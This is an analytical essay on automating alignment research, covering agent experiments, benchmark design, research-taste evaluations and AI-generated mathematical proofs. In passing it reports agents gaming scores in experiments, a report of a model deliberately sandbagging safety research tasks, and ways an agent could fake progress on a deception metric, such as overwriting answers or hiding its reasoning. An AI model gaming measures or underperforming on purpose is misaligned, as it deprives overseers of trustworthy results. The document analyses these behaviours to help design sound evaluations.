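Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. An agent got a score after every attempt and could change its method and try again within the hour, but the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or did too much damage to the model's other abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on other abilities and scored above zero.

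The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Each score contains some random error, so the highest is probably slightly too high. The number of attempts matters even more in the comparison that Anthropic displayed most prominently. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all the ideas from six people. When Anthropic compares the best from each side, the agents' method did 20% better than the top human idea.

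A fairer test would give the human researchers the same feedback and 150 attempts as the agents, or score only each agent's first idea. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They do not claim to have shown that agents have better ideas than people. They also tried giving agents the human-written ideas as starting points, but this did not improve the results, which is relevant to who should choose research directions.

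The cost comparison is more reliable. Chen and colleagues put an agent's cost at about $4 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. But the $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the graphics processors or the salaries of the people who built the system. The April figure of $22 an hour included the cost of training models, which may explain much of the difference.

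### Why the title changed

Chen and colleagues later renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, dropping "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized". They also qualified other claims. In the abstract, they changed "preserving general capability" to "largely preserving" it. The human researchers' "methods" became "one-shot methods". They had originally explained that their tasks were relatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised sentence refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" and no longer calls them objective.

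The main results are the same in both versions, so new data probably did not prompt the changes. Chen and colleagues do not seem to have publicly explained the changes, but each one brings the wording closer to what they found.

Chen and colleagues tested whether repairs damaged the models' general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method only if it made a model clearly worse, and with 200 or 300 questions per test, a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points would usually pass. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten failures being repaired, and on five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but all ten together are hard to attribute to chance, even though the tests used the same questions and some of the same models. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its public summary that the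 fixes improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities".

"Well-characterized" also matters for the argument about agendas, because the agents needed a failure that somebody had already noticed, described and turned into several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Some dangerous failures may be so new or so rare that nobody has written a benchmark for them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that where progress depends on people's judgement instead of benchmarks, agents' errors could mislead researchers even without sabotage.

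### Open questions without a score

AI companies also publish figures for how much of their own research they have automated. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made this estimate itself, using ratings by its own models, and it covers AI development in general, not just alignment research.

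Such figures do not measure whether an agent can take an open question and produce research that experts respect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They gave each paper's central question to an agent and asked members of the original teams, who had already spent months on the same questions, to review the agent's work.

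One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other, a more general machine learning problem, was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resemble its training data.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, GPU time and full web access. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to read.

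The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the people involved, since nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Both papers still failed, with the paper on personas receiving a 2 and the paper on data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers thought that the agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, some of them close to the original teams' early ideas. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests, often with artificial or hand-picked data, and settled for weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. David Africa, who reviewed its paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded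 each one". The agent working on data tried a few ways of detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no method of that kind could work.

The agents regularly sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and the system's built-in reviewer accepted none of them. Its objections overlapped with many that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither looked for a better approach, though both finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

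Kirgis and colleagues repeated the changing-data experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It made no new contribution either, so the failure was probably not due to one model or one piece of software.

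Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work, and each had already answered the question in another way. Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have affected how they designed the test and read the results. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. In the result's favour, the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the experts' reviews for others to check. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions because the original paper on it was not yet public. The result is good evidence about the two models tested and weaker evidence about later ones, which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test on more papers.

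### What people had supplied before the agents started

In all four studies, people had done a good deal of work before the first agent began.

| | Wen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Train a strong model with a weak model's labels | Three failures, with an example of bad behaviour | Ten failures, each defined as a specific behaviour | The central question of an unpublished paper |
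| Measure | Share of the gap recovered | Limits on failures and lost ability, with an AI judge | Three to five benchmarks per failure and a check on other abilities | A conference review form |
| Data | Three sets of problems with hidden answers | Ordinary training data | Benchmarks, with the test questions hidden | None |
| Rules | A vague starting direction for each agent | A fixed order of steps | No stronger teacher, no test data, 30 minutes of training | Limits on time, money and length, and a minimum time for exploration |
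| Infrastructure | Four working methods, helper code, a scoring server and a forum | Tools for writing questions and training models | A monitor, a leaderboard and an isolated scoring program | A computer, web access and AI reviewers |

The studies differ most in how success was measured. In the first three, people had turned a concern about AI into a number that a program could calculate within hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a clear question but left them to decide what would count as an answer, which is where the agents went wrong. This pattern supports the view that alignment research is increasingly limited by how well problems are specified and results are evaluated. Wen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own results, and expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

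Part of this difference may come from the difficulty of the goal, however, because Kirgis and colleagues also set a much higher standard. To succeed in the August study, a method had to beat an untrained model, whereas the papers had to be good enough for a leading conference. None of the four studies ran a direct test, which would give agents the same question with and without a score and have the same experts judge both results.

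A good measure also takes more work than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before they accepted a benchmark. With at least four benchmarks for each of ten failures, this comes to 2,000 items or more, not counting the benchmarks they rejected. Mistakes are easy to make even with care. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact analyses the logs of its own automated research. In one run, the agents reached the top of the scale almost at once, so the score could not guide them further. In another, a researcher who knew the task well did not notice that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the score.

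A3 is a partial exception, because it wrote its own training and test questions from one example. People did this part of the work by hand in August, and if agents learn to do it well, evaluation will become cheaper too. For now, the difference between 5% on A3's own questions and 42% on an outside benchmark is a reason to keep paying people to write independent tests.

The August paper has three authors, and their agents tried 1,601 methods. A person who needed one working day to implement and test each method would take more than six years to try them all. Many of the methods were small variations on one another, so nobody would have hired people to do this. But a group that already has a good way to score results on its problem clearly needs fewer people to run experiments on it.

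This does not mean the group needs fewer people overall. Wen and colleagues began by complaining that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They want agents to take over the well-specified problems so that people can spend their time on vaguer and riskier ones. Hobbhahn's critics, by contrast, had said that good directions were scarce. Both can be right if the field has many promising directions but few that anyone has specified well enough to hand over. In that case, researchers who no longer have to run experiments because agents do it still have plenty to do, provided they can do the vaguer work.

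The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that people who can judge research would be hardest to replace. An agent that can run hundreds of experiments without help reduces the need for engineers, but the project still needed somebody who could see after two days that the approach was failing and start again. The agent also created work for experts, since a thorough review of one paper can take days.

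Agents also relied on published research. In the August study, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one known technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the best result for sycophancy fell from 29% of the gap to 21%. When they prevented agents from reading one another's results, it fell from 23% to 17%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Agents working on a failure that nobody has studied would have no such literature, so people or other agents would have to do the early work.

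The four studies don't report how many hours people spent choosing problems, building tests, repairing software and checking results, which is the figure a funder would most like to have. The $4 and $22 an hour are the costs of running agents once all of that is in place. If the preparation took three people a few weeks and the same system can handle dozens of new failures, automation has already made this kind of research very cheap, but if each new failure needs months of benchmark work, most of the cost is still salaries.

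## What must an agenda contain before AI systems can work on it?

In the experiments where agents succeeded, people had first decided what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, treats that decision as a different kind of work from running experiments. His note, which the research organisation Forethought published in November, divides alignment work into three types:

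- Empirical research is the design and running of experiments, given some idea of what the researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual research is theory and judgement about what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. An agent that compares ways of reducing sycophancy is doing empirical research, while one that screens the training data for a company's next model is doing direct work. He separates the types of work because automating them takes different abilities, and because a subtly misaligned system could do more damage in some types than in others.

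He puts the design of benchmarks and other metrics under conceptual research, although the people who run experiments usually do it and he agrees that it is often the hardest part of their work. His reason is that he finds it easy to imagine AI systems automating the rest of empirical research but not this part. The skills needed to run alignment experiments are much the same as those needed to make AI more capable, so companies will develop them anyway. Conceptual research is harder to automate because it gives no reliable signal of progress to train on.

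Cotton-Barratt therefore sees little need to speed up the automation of empirical alignment research. If a lot of it arrives before the other types, he expects complementary work to become more important, especially better specifying the metrics that agents should measure or try to improve. Like the wider argument for agendas, this holds only while AI systems are better at running experiments than at designing metrics. He would like to shorten that period, for example with benchmarks for conceptual research, but calls the effort "somewhat fraught" because it could also feed into dangerous technologies.

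### Tasks with a score

In a number-go-up task, success is a score that anyone can easily measure. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the standard example, a language model's error in predicting internet text. Its examples from alignment include how often a model flatters users, exploits flaws in its reward, or gives reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

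According to Carlsmith, most science is harder to judge than this. Biologists also have to decide whether an experiment was worth running and how to interpret it, but further experiments usually lead experts to agree. He worries most about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements last.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post of 22 November, adds further examples. In an auditing game, a team looks for a flaw that others have hidden in a model. Other tasks include making a model resist jailbreaks and improving a small model's behaviour with further training. frmsaul thinks that people can delegate such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because they can check the score for themselves. That holds only if the agent cannot tamper with the scoring or find a trick the designers missed, as some agents did in the weak-to-strong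 experiment.

AISafetyResearchBench does not exist yet, but frmsaul proposes that the field build it as a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. Smaller benchmarks such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench each cover one part. A comprehensive benchmark could help researchers decide which tasks to give to which model, and AI companies might compete to top its leaderboard. It might also reveal sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. frmsaul cites a report by OpenAI that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on safety research tasks. Because a low score could also reflect inability, testers would need to compare it with the model's performance on similar tasks unrelated to safety.

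Under frmsaul's proposal, people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving and why, describe threats, design new metrics and interpret surprising results. Some questions are also hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A high score on the proposed benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could do the rest of the research. *Takes on automating alignment* recommends starting from what agents are good at. Models do well on long tasks when they can see whether they are making progress, so researchers should look for alignment tasks of that kind, or for measurable tasks that would help alignment indirectly.

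### From a worry to a specification

The worry that a model may deceive its users is reasonable but too vague to assign to an AI agent. An agent told to "reduce deception" might train a model to stop writing fiction, or spend its time correcting honest mistakes. The following example, with invented figures, turns part of the worry into a problem an agent could work on.

An agenda must begin with a claim to test. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes fails at a task, and the failures are recorded in a log it can read. The claim might be that a certain training method will make the assistant report those failures more honestly. Researchers need the log to establish what the assistant had reason to believe. Without it, they could not tell lies from mistakes, and an AI system working on the agenda could appear to reduce deception just by making the assistant better informed.

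The assistant might still misread a log. The researchers therefore ask the untrained assistant what each log shows, in a separate conversation where it has nothing to hide, and keep only the tasks whose logs it reads correctly. They must finalise this list before training starts. Otherwise, an agent could improve the result by making the assistant worse at reading logs, which would remove the difficult cases from the list.

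The obvious measure is the share of failures that the assistant admits. An agent could raise this to 100% by training the assistant to say that it always fails, so the measure has to cover successes as well:

score = (f + s) / 2,

where f is the share of failed tasks that the assistant plainly reports as failures, and s is the share of successful tasks that it plainly reports as successes. If the untrained assistant admits 60% of its failures and reports 98% of its successes, it scores 79%. An assistant that always claims to have failed scores 50%. One that always gives a vague answer scores zero.

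A held-out test is necessary because the agent may learn the quirks of the tasks it practises on. If every failed log ends with the same error message, for example, the agent might train the assistant to look for that message. The held-out tasks should therefore be of another kind, such as literature searches or data analysis. The agent should not see its scores on them while it works, because with enough attempts it could find a method that scores well by luck. Suppose a test has 200 failed and 200 successful tasks, and the agent tries 100 methods that do nothing. If the random errors in the scores are independent, the best method will still appear to gain about 4.5 points. Scoring only the agent's final choice on fresh tasks avoids this bias.

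Even with a good test, an agent could score close to 100% by adding a small program that reads the log and overwrites the assistant's answer. It could also copy the answers of a more honest and capable model, which would not help with the most capable model. Or it could penalise the assistant whenever its written reasoning mentions hiding a failure, but the assistant might learn to omit that reasoning and keep misleading people. The specification should forbid these methods, cap the training budget and say how much other ability the assistant may lose. The right limits depend on the purpose, so a company that only wants accurate reports from its product next month should allow the program that reads the log.

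The specification also needs a result that would end the line of work. Without one, an agent may abandon an approach too early, as both agents did in the experiment with unpublished conference papers, or keep adjusting a method that will never work. To prevent both, the researchers could require at least 50 attempts across five approaches, and stop if the best method then gains less than 5 points on the held-out test. With 400 tasks, 5 points is about twice the random error in the difference between two scores. They should also stop if people read 100 of the apparent lies and find more than 20 honest misunderstandings, because the score would then be measuring something other than deception. The agent must be free to report either outcome as its finding.

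All this covers one kind of deception. An assistant could do well on the test and still mislead people with carefully selected truths, or lie when no log exists. Researchers would have to write other specifications for those cases, and someone would have to judge whether together they cover the original worry.

### Problems written for outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tried to write alignment problems that people outside the field can work on. It reports that the first round of its Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025, awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each, and that researchers in any discipline can receive up to £1 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that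 do not attempt them.

Those goals are far too broad to hand to someone outside the team. To find smaller problems, UK AISI sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Where the argument has a gap, the team tries to state what is missing as a well-defined problem in an existing field, often theoretical computer science. A specialist in that field can then work on it without mastering the rest of the agenda.

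One such gap concerns the people who judge debates between AI systems. They make systematic mistakes, which don't average out as random noise would. UK AISI proposed assuming that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions they are asked. The debate protocol should then detect whether errors on that fraction could reverse the final answer, and report uncertainty if they could. For instance, if ε is 1% and the answer depends on 1,000 equally weighted human judgements, the protocol has to allow for any ten of them being wrong. This is still a big assumption about people, as UK AISI acknowledges, but it is weaker than assuming random errors, and a theorist can try to prove something about it.

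The problem statements also include suggested reading and identify questions that seem to have no earlier work. One problem, from UK AISI, is to build a benchmark for how well AI systems can judge research advice, and to show that scores on it do not simply rise with general progress in AI. An experienced researcher could start from this statement, but an agent would need more, above all a way to tell which advice was good.

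Some parts of UK AISI's agenda are more precise than others. UK AISI says that many of its questions concern scalable oversight and debate, and that it wants to describe other areas in similar detail. It also accepts proposals on problems it has not listed. Otherwise, areas that nobody has described well might get no applicants.

### Formally stated problems

A theorem stated in Lean is about as precise as a specification can be. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof and have a computer check every step. The claim is the theorem, and the measure is whether the proof passes. The proof may use any method the rules of logic allow, but it may not add axioms or use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which leaves a step unproved. It needs no held-out test because it covers every case. A proof that the theorem is false would end the work.

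In March 2026 Africa tentatively estimated that AI would automate well-scoped mathematics and theory about 6 to 12 months after empirical machine learning. The best models had solved about half of the easier FrontierMath problems and a similar share of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark, so he judged scoped theory to be roughly as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. He expected AI to do nearly all specified empirical work by between September 2026 and March 2027, which would put theory between March 2027 and March 2028.

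The first major result came on 8 September, when OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and took an average of about three hours of computing each. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known question in theoretical computer science. Later that month OpenAI claimed to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which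 posits a limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem, and proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound.

Independent mathematicians have not verified many of these claims. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says that 300 of the results released on 6 October have Lean proofs. Within two days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted on the release had not endorsed the findings. OpenAI published its proofs about the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis for experts to study, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, from early November, mentions no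 independent confirmation of either.

The Yang–Mills proof has had a narrower check. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and the physicists said they did not fully understand it.

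The written proof of the Navier–Stokes result differs from the Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that one estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch, and OpenAI confirmed it. Independent researchers were still checking the result in mid-October. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mismatch mainly casts doubt on the written proof.

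A simple test by Bastounis and colleagues shows how such a mismatch can arise. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The new proof passed because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is the one requested. A group that wants to know why an oversight protocol is safe, and not only that it is, would have to specify and check the explanation separately.

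Even if many of the unverified claims turn out to be wrong, the results count against Africa's estimate for problems that people have already stated. But they do not show that AI can do nearly all theoretical work. OpenAI used an unreleased model and published results on only a fraction of the problems it had tried. The comparison with empirical research is also uneven, because the agents that failed to write acceptable machine learning papers in July had no formal statement to prove. The difference may therefore have more to do with how precisely the tasks were specified than with the subject. Proving theorems that other people have stated also leaves out abstraction, the step in theory that Africa had reported as hard to check.

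The Navier–Stokes problem shows how much can depend on how a problem is worded. Charles Fefferman's official version, written in 2000, allows solutions in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether the equations break down without one. OpenAI's proof relies on a specially constructed force, and three other mathematicians soon proved that its method cannot work without such a force. OpenAI's agents broke no rule, since Fefferman had listed this option openly and two mathematicians had spent years pursuing it. The agents solved the problem as written but left open the question that interested most experts.

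### When the measure misses the point

The main objection to precise specification is that if funders favour problems that agents can work on, researchers will choose concerns that are easy to score and neglect the rest. This objection is more serious in alignment than in fluid dynamics, because alignment researchers often can't say what measure they would have preferred. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* classes "measuring what you care about" as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People therefore can't assume that they will recognise a bad measure.

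*Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* applies a related engineering distinction to safety. Verification is checking that a system was built correctly, and validation is checking that it was the right system to build. Agents can do a great deal of verification against a given measure without making any progress on validation. Cheap labour may even make this problem worse, because many methods that improve results on a poor measure can make the field look successful.

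The usual reply is that people can revise a measure when they find out how it fails. The researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment changed their rules after agents found tricks. In mathematics, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, claiming to answer the stricter Navier–Stokes question by showing that the equations can break down without an outside force. Mathematicians had wanted that result for decades, so criticism of OpenAI's proof may not have prompted the paper.

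Revision also takes work that a proof checker cannot do. On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran its 17 million lines of Lean through several proof checkers. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only the statement at the top of the file, and a person must confirm that this statement matches the real problem. By 25 November, nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming this for either proof.

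Many experts can make that comparison for a famous conjecture, but a flaw in a measure of deception may go unnoticed, because a model that has learned to pass the test gives the same answers on it as an honest one. Researchers can revise such a measure only if they have other evidence, such as transcript reviews, another group's tests or user complaints. The specification should state who collects this evidence and who may change the measure, since anyone who can change it after seeing the results can make a favoured method win. The reply is therefore convincing for faults that show up in ordinary use, such as sycophancy, but much weaker for faults that a model might conceal until it had a reason to act on them.

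## Could AI systems choose the research directions too?

The case for spending on agendas assumes that people will keep writing them. If AI systems learned to choose and specify problems as well as experienced researchers do, human-written agendas would lose value, just as human execution had. In the earlier example of a group of 20, nobody would write specifications, about 17 people would check results and 3 would oversee execution. People would still have to decide what they want from AI systems and which risks they accept. But funding an agenda that takes two years to write would be a poor use of money if an AI system could write a better one in the meantime.

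Choosing research directions takes research taste, which AI companies have a commercial reason to develop. *TastyBench* (2025) argues that a model with taste gets more out of its computing power because it picks the right experiment to run. The project tested for taste by asking models to predict, from summaries of papers, which would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citations may be a poor measure of taste.

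### Comparing models with researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used researchers' opinions instead of citations. Their benchmark, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, measures how often a model prefers the same AI safety proposal as an experienced researcher. They built it in five steps:

1. They took 93 proposals that people had written for the fellowship and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have prompted them. After adding some questions of their own, they kept 45.
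2. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals for each question. AI graders, with some human guidance, narrowed these to three per question, or 135 in all.
3. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three.
4. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores.
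5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92.

Random guessing would match the researcher's choice 50% of the time. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, matched it about 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

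The 77% figure depends heavily on the last two steps. The next table shows how often researchers agreed about proposals written for the same question.

| Preferences compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence and scores at least two points apart | 46% | 83% |

The last row covers only 26 comparisons before discussion and 18 after it, but the table suggests that discussion helped only when researchers were confident afterwards. Some disagreements were easy to clear up, such as the 17% that arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Substantive disagreements included the 23% in which researchers expected different experimental results and the 21% in which they weighted importance, novelty and ease of completion differently.

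The models' scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is what 19 independent guessers would produce on 92 questions. The best of those guessers would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's lead means little by itself. The comparison is only approximate, because models tend to make similar choices rather than independent ones.

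Models show some signs of real ability. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. It also agreed with researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, it agreed on only 31% when it could see the question. Baig and colleagues think that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, although they are instructed not to. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on those pairs. The team concludes that future models could close the gap with people. This is plausible, but 18 pairs are too few to show how much of the gap comes from this fault.

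Scores also varied a good deal with the wording of the task. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own opinion. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing examples of researchers' earlier ratings, although models often used such examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked. The 60% figure is therefore a rough estimate of what mid-2026 models could do. The newest model in the study is Opus 5, released in July 2026, so the results do not show whether later models have closed the gap.

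A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the comparison with people in *TASTE* is also flawed, because the researchers had a chance to discuss the proposals and the models did not. One of the benchmark's authors agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

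### What agreement can show

A model that scored 77% would be about as good as one researcher at predicting what another prefers. It would be useful for quick first opinions on proposals, but its score would not show that it could pick projects that succeed, because nobody carried out the projects in the benchmark. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

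Agreement is particularly weak evidence if researchers make the same mistakes. The ten researchers came from two organisations with overlapping interests, and two of them supplied the preferred answer for 65 of the 92 pairs. Training a model to match such preferences could make it better at writing proposals these researchers like, whether or not the research is good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the general danger that optimisation leaves behind the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch.

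In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals in the selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors that an AI system had written them. Nobody noticed. One proposal came last and the other came 37th out of 74. They had picked the two from 40, so much of the judgement about which ideas were good came from people. They took the result partly as a sign that models can write good proposals and partly as a sign that hurried reviewers cannot judge them well.

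Carrying out the proposals would be a better test, but it would be expensive. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea from either a person or a language model. At $150 an hour, the rate for researchers in the August study of automated alignment research, this work would cost about $645,000.

### Agents that started from human ideas

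The August study is the main evidence that agents can work without human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human-written idea each and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Chen and colleagues concluded that current agents "may not need guidance from experienced researchers".

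That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could then drop it for something better. Both groups also read the same survey of published methods, most of which people had presumably devised. For this reason, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether it matters who sets the initial direction, not whether human ideas help.

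The initial direction was also narrow. Before any agent started, people had chosen the failure to repair, the benchmarks that defined success and the methods that were off limits. That left only the choice of training method, which an agent could test within an hour. The experiment is good evidence that people don't need to suggest methods for a well-defined problem with a large literature. To learn whether agents can choose problems, researchers might give them the records of a model in daily use and ask which of its faults most deserves study.

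In the April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, agents had done better with different vague suggestions than with none. One possible reason is that those suggestions kept the agents from all trying the same thing, whereas the August survey already offered plenty of options. Chen and colleagues also got more novel methods from agents by having an AI judge reject any that were not new enough. On a 100-point scale, the novelty of the best method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, it rose from 42 to 66, compared with 41 for the human ideas. In the conversational audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So people can get unusual ideas from agents by asking for them, but they still need a way to find out which ones are good.

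### Judging arguments

Much of the work of setting an agenda consists of argument, for instance about which failures will matter in systems that do not exist yet. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measured how well models handle such arguments. Their index combines three benchmarks:

- The largest, with 60% of the weight, has 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. A model rates each argument, and its score depends on how closely it matches human ratings.
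- Another 20% depends on consistency. A model should never, for example, give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
- The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, many of them about an agent that deals with copies of itself.

Random guessing scores 0. Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85 on the first benchmark, which puts the ceiling for the whole index at

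0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026 Opus 5 had the highest score on the benchmark of arguments, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the benchmark would begin to saturate in about a year.

This is much faster progress than the results on research proposals would suggest. Opus 5 led the conceptual index but did no better than chance in the main test of TASTE. Noise may explain some of the difference, because each model's TASTE score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The tasks also differ, since a model can often find the flaw in an argument from the text alone, whereas comparing two proposals requires guessing how the experiments will turn out. The index is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments. It is evidence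 that AI will soon be a useful critic of agendas, but weaker evidence about whether AI can choose between them.

### Two forecasts

Africa forecast that AI would not take over much research taste within 18 months, a period that ends in September 2027, mainly because judgements of research taste are hard to check and feedback on them arrives slowly.

*Does AI speed up research?* gives another reason for doubt, comparing an AI agent to a cheap robot that picks apples but can reach only the low branches. It estimates that agents in March 2026 could improve an already advanced algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week. Running the agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth of improvement. On this view, the agent had already found what it could reach, and more attempts will not make up for AI's lack of the taste needed to find groundbreaking ideas. But the diminishing returns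 could have other causes, such as a limit on how long agents can pursue one line of work.

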